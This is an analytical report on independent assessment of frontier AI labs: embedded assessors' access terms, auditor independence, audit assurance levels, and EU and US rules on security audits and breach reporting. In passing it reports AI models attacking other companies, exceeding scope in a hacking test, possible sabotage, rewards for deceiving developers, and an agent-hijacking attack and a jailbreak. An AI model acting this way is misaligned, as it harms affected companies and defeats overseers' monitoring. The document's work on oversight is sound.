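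Apollo's terms also contain an unusual clause on attestation, a formal confirmation by OpenAI that a statement is true. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo needs to find a log that proves it or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The clause reasonably protects OpenAI from unverified rumors, but when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI may be able to guess which employee spoke to Apollo.

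METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey that would also have covered internal incidents. The two have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

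Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A conflict-of-interest disclosure should cover a takeover approach like that.

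The table compares the embedded assessments at both labs, based on accounts by appdated, Transluce, thezvi and Mother Jones. A dash means that none of them gives that term.

| Lab and assessor | Staff | Length | Access | Exclusions | Lab's redaction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SecureBio (tier 1) | – | – | Enough for a narrowly defined review | – | Anthropic must approve publication |
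| Anthropic, Faculty (tier 2) | – | – | Broader information | – | Narrow redactions, which Faculty can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, METR (tier 3) | 6 | – | Close to an employee's, including internal development systems | Customer data, legally protected business information, model architecture | Redactions with reasons, no veto |
| OpenAI, Apollo | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings |
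| OpenAI, METR | – | – | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs, in this phase | – |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Each approved by OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Publication of results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | – | – | Model internals and training runs | – | – |

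On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for an assessor than any of OpenAI's. METR gets an employee's access minus a list of exclusions, so it has access to anything the list omits. OpenAI instead lists what assessors can access and adds to it when asked, so anything the list omits is unavailable until they request it.

### Is Apollo's access like an employee's?

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said publicly that OpenAI was not keeping this promise. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report, he complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training.

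Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating. He added that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

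Much of what the two men said can be true at once. Chen confirmed that he meant OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run ever, measured by computing power. That run can still be only one part of one model's training.

Meinke is right that the access isn't like an employee's, and the published terms showed this before he complained. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

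OpenAI's answer was that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In October, METR proposed access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Such an employee presumably doesn't see everything either, but can message a colleague without asking the company first.

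It is less clear whether Apollo has enough access to do its job. One training run could disprove the claim that training did not encourage subversion, if it showed even a single reward for deceiving the developers. But one run can't prove the claim, because the problem might be in a run that Apollo never saw. Nightingale calls the access insufficient and expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms allow it to publish that result, which would be embarrassing enough to give OpenAI a reason to offer more access.

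### Company security or model behaviour

Few of these engagements test whether someone could break into a lab or steal its weights. Joyce and Carlin's brief included company security, which is also in scope for researchers who report flaws under OpenAI's disclosure policy. Government testers sometimes work on the security of products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer.

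METR's monitoring work, at Anthropic in March and with Redwood at OpenAI in the summer, is partly about company security because it tests a control on AI agents that have insider access. The Hugging Face investigation followed a security failure, but METR and Greenblatt mainly studied why the agents acted as they did and how they worked together. METR may examine security more closely at Anthropic, since its agreement covers incidents and METR can use internal systems. SecureBio is assessing how dangerous a model could be if misused, and appdated doesn't specify what Faculty will examine.

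All four of OpenAI's November agreements are about model behaviour. Apollo's question about whether anyone would notice, and METR's possible second assessment, come closest to security.

OpenAI says that since July it has cut its research clusters off from the internet, put models in stronger sandboxes and had teams of its own strongest models attack these defences continuously. None of the four agreements, as announced, assigns an outsider to check that the new defences work or to find out whether a dishonest researcher could steal the weights.

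## Whether a paid outsider can be independent

If OpenAI hired a firm to test those new defences, OpenAI would probably choose the firm, pay it, decide which systems it could attack and have a say in what it published. People call an assessor "independent" when a lab lacks any one of these four powers, even if the lab has the other three.

### Payment, choice, scope and publication

Transluce meets the usual test of independence because it takes no money from OpenAI. But OpenAI still vets Transluce's team, controls its access and can redact its report.

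The lab pays a bug-bounty researcher but doesn't choose her, and it can't replace her with someone more lenient. The lab still sets the scope and can delay publication.

The UK AI Security Institute probably comes closest to all four kinds of independence. It runs on public money, and it designed its own hacking test in July and published the results. But it still relies on labs for access to unreleased models. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic even if the company objects, though Anthropic chose METR and limited what it may see.

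The most important kind of independence depends on who will rely on the work. A board that gets the full report should worry mainly about scope, because management may have kept the assessor away from the weakest systems. The public should worry mainly about publication, because if a lab can withhold unfavorable reports, the favorable ones are weak evidence, even if a charity paid for them. Payment is the easiest of the four kinds to disclose and probably gets more attention than it deserves.

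### The argument against paid outsiders

Critics of paid assessment argue that a firm will soften its findings because it needs the lab to hire it again, and the lab can drop a firm that criticises it. They conclude that nobody should accept the firm's word that the lab is secure.

A lab can drop a critical security tester more easily than a company can drop a critical financial auditor. A company listed in the United States can change its auditor, but it must have one, and it has to tell investors about the change and any serious disagreement that preceded it. A lab that drops a security tester usually doesn't have to replace the tester or tell anyone. Some assessors have a little protection because they are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier models, so a lab that quarrels with one group has few others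 to hire. Ordinary penetration testers are much easier to replace.

A firm's dependence on repeat business can be measured partly by each client's share of its income. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that worked only for frontier labs, each paying the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15 percent and eleven to keep each below 10. Irregular has tested models for at least four labs. If those four were its only clients and paid equally, each would supply a quarter of its income. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, or that firms may need other kinds of client.

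A firm with several clients can more easily survive losing one. But the labs can talk to each other, and a firm with a reputation for harshness might lose all its clients. Unpaid assessors have a similar problem, because they need a lab's goodwill to get access to its next model.

It is harder to establish whether dependent firms soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. Some evidence from AI assessors points the other way. Apollo's head of research publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its promise on access while Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, although he was complaining about terms and had no findings to soften yet.

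METR has found a way to make some softening of reviews visible. It reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which concerns harm the model might do on its own initiative, and Anthropic sent it a changed version on March 3. METR (2026) published its reviews of both, with an appendix on how they differ. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Readers can check whether the reviewer's opinion became more favorable because the report improved, but they can't see what changed in private drafts.

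Even if softening is common, it makes clean reports less reliable to a greater extent than critical ones. Suppose that half of all labs have strong security, and that an honest assessor would give a clean report to 90 percent of the strong labs and 30 percent of the weak ones. A lab with a clean report then has a 75 percent chance of being strong. Now suppose the assessor is afraid of losing clients and turns half of its critical reports into clean ones. The chance that a lab with a clean report is strong falls to 59 percent, but the chance that a lab with a critical report is weak stays at 87.5 percent.

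So the argument is a good reason to discount a paid firm's approval. It gives no reason to ignore the firm's criticism.

### Reputation, liability and other people's money

The usual defense of paid outsiders, that a firm known for approving everyone will soon have nothing to sell, holds only if the firm's mistakes come to light. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting, collapsed in 2002, after Enron's fraud had become public. A thief who copies model weights may leave no trace, so a firm that wrongly vouched for a lab's security might keep its reputation for years. Reputation is a better safeguard for evaluations of a model's hacking ability, because later tests can expose a score that was too low.

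Professional liability means that people who relied on a careless opinion can sue whoever signed it. Brundage and colleagues worry, however, that assessors with far less money than the labs will face undue legal risk. They propose safe harbours, which would legally protect assessors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. By their estimate METR has 21 to 50 staff, and no organisation of that size could compensate the victims of a stolen frontier model. It seems right to hold assessors liable for dishonesty or gross carelessness, but hardly anyone would be willing to do the work if they were liable for every flaw they missed.

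Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessments could be funded by insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-risk sectors, or a levy on the industry, instead of by the lab. They estimate that a fairly thorough assessment costs $1 million or more, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Money is not the obstacle, since a $1 million assessment would add at most half a percent to that cost.

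Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate answers, but only about losses they cover. If a foreign state quietly copied a model and used it against hospitals, the lab might never make a claim. Insurers would probably pay for good tests of customer-data security and care less about the security of model weights.

If a third party assigned assessors, a lab could no longer drop its critics. Labs could pay into a pool, and an outside body could pick the assessor for each job and decide whether to use it again. The lab could still be slow to hand over documents, and with so few qualified firms, the body would often have to choose one that has worked for the lab or for a rival. Even so, this looks like the best of the four replies, because it addresses the choice of assessor as well as payment. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model. They say the evidence is thin and ask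 for progress by the end of 2026.

### Examining the whole company

A perfectly independent assessor can still be looking at the wrong thing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge a company as a whole, because they can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

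- The auditor examines the well-behaved public model, while an internal one has wider permissions and weaker controls.
- The lab changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, and the conclusion no longer applies.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are unsafe together, as when a program links many harmless-looking requests.
- The public service has strong security, while the training machines and the stored weights do not.

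Theft of the weights falls under the last of these, because the safeguards the auditor admired on the public service don't apply to a stolen copy.

An auditor therefore has to examine a lab's models, software, computing hardware, and decision-making. Hardware is the least obvious of these. A lab that can't account for a large share of its computing power may be hiding a training run, or may not know what its own staff are doing.

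The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They don't measure how good the lab is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a lab's security is terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an interface, filters on and off, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
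| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Problems in the parts they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
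| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, physical tests of hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They stress that the cost figures are very uncertain.

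Independence rules tighten with each level. At AAL-1, an auditor mostly has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and a spread of clients. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the auditor's money to come from someone other than the lab. The paper therefore accepts auditors paid by the lab at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels anyone can reach soon.

Their example of an early AAL-1 audit is METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed this argument about model behaviour and did not try to steal anything. METR's current agreement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since it gives METR access to internal systems.

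The proposal has other limits. Nobody has agreed detailed criteria for auditors to apply, and without them two auditors could reach the same assurance level and disagree about the same lab. A team that has to cover a whole company may also look at everything briefly and miss the one setting that matters. Brundage and colleagues address this by letting specialists, such as penetration testers, do separate parts while a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole. That seems sensible, provided the lead auditor sees the testers' full report, since labs often commission such tests separately.

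### When testers join the lab

In 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that stress-tests AI systems, to improve its internal testing, according to an Axios report relayed by Social Media Today. The hiring is not improper, and it gives Meta their skills all year instead of for a few weeks. But three experienced people no longer work as outsiders, and Meta now decides what happens to their findings. If Virtue AI ever tests Meta's models, its staff may be evaluating their former bosses' work.

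The prospect of a job at a lab can also affect findings, because a tester who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the lab. Cooling-off periods weaken that motive without removing it. They also have a serious drawback, because the field has only a few hundred people and former lab employees are often the ones who know which logs exist and which nobody reads. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a lab could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the lab and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

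An assessor can get too close to a lab without changing employer. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo fears that assessors with a badge and a desk will go to the Friday drinks and make friends with the people they ought to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

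Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He is probably right on both points, so some of the danger is inherent in the work. An assessment team could reduce that danger by rotating the people on site and having a colleague who has never met the lab's staff decide what the evidence supports.

### An expert who works for nothing

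In June 2026 Anthropic showed Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, a White House report on a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said the testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then took some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

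Anthropic did not pay Moussouris, and she was evidently free to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic chose both her and the document, and it had a lot to gain from a favourable opinion because the government had just restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their possible use in cyberattacks. An unpaid expert may also hope for paid work or access later, although nothing suggests that Moussouris did.

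Her opinion is more useful than a bare endorsement because she described what the testers did, so other experts can dispute it. One objection is that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can tell from the repair where the flaw was. She would presumably answer that defenders need this help and that a ban would hurt them most, and knowing who paid her doesn't settle whether she is right.

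### What Anthropic's Trust can demand

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Since April 29, 2026, it has had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, lets the Trust ask for a review of a whole report or of particular sections. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. The reviewers get a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

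Under Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules, neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The rules are looser about where a reviewing firm's income comes from. Anthropic's example of a team to avoid is one that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that got 90 percent of its revenue from labs might still qualify.

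Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that it omits information that matters. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the Trust can declare on its own that a report is significantly redacted.

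The Trust could have someone review the section on the security of model weights, but this would be a review of a document, since nothing in the policy lets the Trust order a penetration test. The policy also calls for reviewers with experience evaluating dangerous capabilities, which is the wrong experience for judging a network's security. The review can be private, and the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic or the Trust decides that, so the public might never hear about an unfavorable review. Anthropic's board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, without its consent.

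According to The Next Web, the Trust had not yet asked for a review when Anthropic published its August report. This may be because Anthropic had arranged some reviews itself. But Anthropic revealed in the report that filters had been off on contractor platforms for eleven months, and that would have been a good occasion for the Trust to ask.

### How much to publish

A public summary of a security review has to leave some things out, such as the address of a server with an unrepaired flaw. Chiodo therefore overstated the case, at least for security work, in telling Krywko that a lab which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards makes the better point that redactions will be political and commercial decisions. The same paragraph often contains both a lab's secrets and findings that would embarrass it.

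A decent test is whether a defence still works once the attacker knows about it. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned security controls, which it keeps on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The list includes temporary access to weights, sweeps for listening devices, outside red teams that imitate dishonest insiders, and decoys such as fake model weights. Announcing that decoys exist probably helps the defence, because a thief then has to doubt every file, but revealing which files are decoys would make them useless.

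By that test a lab can publish more than the basic facts of a red-team exercise. It can add who chose and paid the assessors, which systems they didn't examine, and how many of the serious weaknesses they found are still open after, say, 90 days. It can describe the attacks once someone has retested the repairs. Alarm thresholds and the names of people who hold keys should stay private indefinitely. A lab might, for instance, write:

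> Over six weeks, a firm chosen by our board tried to take a dummy weights file from our research cluster, starting with a researcher's account. It succeeded by two routes. The firm has tested our repair to one, and we are still repairing the other. It did not examine our overseas data centres.

The admission about the second route could inform customers and regulators, who may not assume that any route to the weights exists. It might also encourage an attacker, though anyone able to steal the weights already assumes there is one.

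Readers also need to know when something is missing. The contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report includes a redacted appendix just before the section on weight security, and since July the company has had to disclose every redaction. Unmarked omissions are harder to deal with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the candour of the August edition, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

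An outsider who has read the full version can replace some of that presumption with evidence. For its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public material. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that a company's public summary is fair, and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration. At a minimum, the outsider can say whether the missing material would change a reader's mind about the risk, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

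## What law and public commitments require

A lab that dislikes an assessor's terms can usually do without the assessor. The European Union and three American states now have laws that limit this freedom, but most of these laws still allow a lab to refuse to let outsiders assess its security.

A rule can require a lab to have decent security, describe it, let an outsider check it, or report a breach. These duties are separate, so a lab with terrible security can meet a duty to describe it by publishing an accurate account.

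The table is current as of December 2026. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

| Rule and who it covers | Have security | Describe it | Outside check of security | Report a breach | Dates and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: the most capable models, as a rule those trained with more than 10^25 operations | "Adequate" cybersecurity | To the AI Office in full, sometimes to the public in summary | Only if the lab's own expertise is inadequate | AI Office, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026; fines up to 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
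| California SB 53: models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Whatever the lab's published framework promises | Publicly | None | State emergency office, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | From January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: similar to California | As in California | Publicly | None | State officials, within 72 hours | From January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
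| Illinois SB 315: similar to California | As in California | Publicly | Annual independent audit | State officials, within 72 hours | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028; the attorney general enforces it |
| White House accord: six companies that signed | Controls on how models behave | No duty to publish | An external auditor, for those controls | None | Signed September 2026; no penalties |

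### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to give each model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't define "adequate". The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which labs can choose to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a lab that doesn't sign can use other means to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

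A lab that signs must write a security goal naming the attackers it plans to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the lab expects. This would make it hard for a signatory to leave out sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did.

Under the measures listed in the Code, a lab keeps a register of every device that holds unreleased weights and sets alerts for anyone copying them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security and runs background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to them. At least every six months, it reviews who has access. Most of these measures would fit into RAND's second and third security levels. A lab can replace any measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the change to the AI Office. It doesn't have to follow any of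 them for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

The Code requires regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the lab makes that judgement first. The rule is weak because a lab with poor security staff may well not notice that its expertise is inadequate. Signatories also agree to frequent red-teaming and to bug bounties, both "as appropriate", but their own employees can do the red-teaming.

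The Code is much stricter about testing what a model can do. A lab must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or the lab has searched and found nobody suitable. The drafters may have reasoned that labs can hire experienced security engineers, while few people know how to evaluate a frontier model.

If an outsider reviews the lab's security, the lab includes the review in its report to the AI Office, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office sees the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

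Labs may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. This clause protects evaluators from labs that want to learn their test questions. But it looks awkward after the breaches of 2026, because Anthropic found its models' attacks by searching stored transcripts. A lab should therefore get the evaluator's permission in the contract.

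### The Commission's August requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and used it that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent developers formal requests for information about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent a separate set of requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Some reports, such as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), applied that number to all the requests, which makes the security inquiry sound broader than it probably was.

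The Commission didn't publish the recipients' names. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews story, reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office had found those documents insufficient.

A developer has to answer such a request, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act, and can appoint independent experts to do it. The lab couldn't bargain over those experts' access. They might not be allowed to test the network where the lab keeps the weights, though, because Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate a model.

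Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The difficulty is probably that the Act regulates models on the European market, and some of the models that attacked other companies were unreleased. The Code's wording helps the Commission because signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release.

### California, New York and Illinois

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), all three state laws require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents.

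None of the three sets a minimum level of security. In Illinois, for example, a large developer has to publish how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It then has to do what it published. A lab can therefore reduce its duties by promising less, for example by never promising to check its contractors. It must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so a lab that has promised those checks breaks the law if it quietly stops them.

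Only Illinois requires developers to bring in an outsider. A large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and for publishing the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. This would give an employee like OpenAI's dismissed researchers at least a defined channel inside the company.

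The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor doesn't have to try to break in. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue under it over a careless audit. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft lists only one specific penalty, $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns and runs the company, which is a negligible sum for a frontier lab.

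Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern outside assessors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill would force a lab to hire an auditor. In July 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still counted California among the states with no audit requirement. It is unclear whether either bill advanced before the session ended in August.

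Congress could also replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trahan now wants the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

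### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

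Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check the monitoring, working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and having an independent board committee receive reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The controls concern what models can do and whether they hack into other systems, so a company could comply fully without having an outsider check whether its model weights could be stolen.

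Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't a statute, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree on what to test. A company that falsely told customers it had complied might face an ordinary claim for deception, but a company that did nothing and said nothing would not.

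On December 3, after signing the accord, the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027. With only four weeks to find an auditor in such a small field, a company will probably pick one it already knows.

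### What a government institute can add

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AISI also work with labs by agreement. Private firms can't match their access to classified information.

A lab planning its defences has to guess who is targeting it, but an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has bought a flaw in the lab's login software or approached one of its engineers. An institute whose staff have security clearance can pass this on to cleared people at the lab, or turn it into advice that doesn't reveal the source, such as a recommendation to replace a certain router. It can also base a test on methods that a foreign service has used, while a commercial red team would have to imagine them.

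Classified knowledge also helps with testing models. Anthropic had the US nuclear weapons agency test what Claude could tell someone about building a nuclear weapon, because private testers can't lawfully hold the classified information they would need to check its answers.

The intelligence agencies decide what an institute may share, and an agency that knows of an unrepaired flaw may prefer to keep using it. A manager may also hesitate to spend millions in response to an unexplained warning. And a government that hopes to use a lab's models is not a neutral assessor.

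Most of the published tests have been of models, filters and products. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent came closest to ordinary security testing. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two flaws in the product and combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. An attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. AISI and CAISI have also attacked Anthropic's filters, and AISI ran the July hacking test in which models exceeded their scope. Neither institute has publicly described an attempt to get weights out of a lab's network, although classified knowledge of attackers would help most there.

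A June 2026 executive order lets labs give the US government early access to new models, an arrangement Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. The signed order cut the review period to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Thirty days is much longer than the week some private evaluators get, but the order again provides access only to a model.

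### A contractor copies the weights

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a lab discovers that a contractor copied an unreleased model's weights to a disk three weeks earlier. As far as the lab knows, nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone. The lab earns more than $500 million a year, sells in Europe and the United States, and has signed both the EU's Code and the White House accord.

Under the Code, the lab must tell the AI Office by March 6, five days after it became aware of the breach. The three weeks in which nobody noticed don't count. Its first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code appears to cover this theft, since it gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example, though a lawyer might argue that it covers only breaches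 the model helped to cause. The Code didn't require an outsider to check the defences beforehand unless the lab had judged its own experts inadequate.

In California, a lab whose model weights are stolen may not have to tell anyone. SB 53 treats the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the thief later uses the model to injure somebody, the lab must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the injury. If the lab sees an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, though by then a warning is of limited use. SB 53 does not require an outside check of the lab's security.

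New York and Illinois give a lab 72 hours, and the software vendor Airia confirms the Illinois figure. Their laws are close enough to California's that the same gap may exist, but a lab's lawyers would have to check the definitions before relying on it. New York requires no outside check. In Illinois, the lab's first annual audit might still be under way in March. Even a finished audit would mainly have established whether the lab followed its framework, so if the framework let approved contractors handle disks, the auditor could have found no violation.

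The White House accord doesn't require the lab to tell anyone outside the company. The lab's external auditor would have examined the controls on the model's behaviour and would have had no particular reason to ask about disks.

None of these rules clearly requires the lab to tell the public. If its shares trade in the United States, stock market rules probably do, because a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds.

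### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The argument for requiring labs to have outside security audits goes roughly like this:

1. If someone steals a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who are neither the lab nor its customers.
2. So a lab left to itself will spend less on security than the public would want.
3. The public can't see how much less, because the lab decides who looks and what they publish.
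4. The law should therefore require somebody to look.

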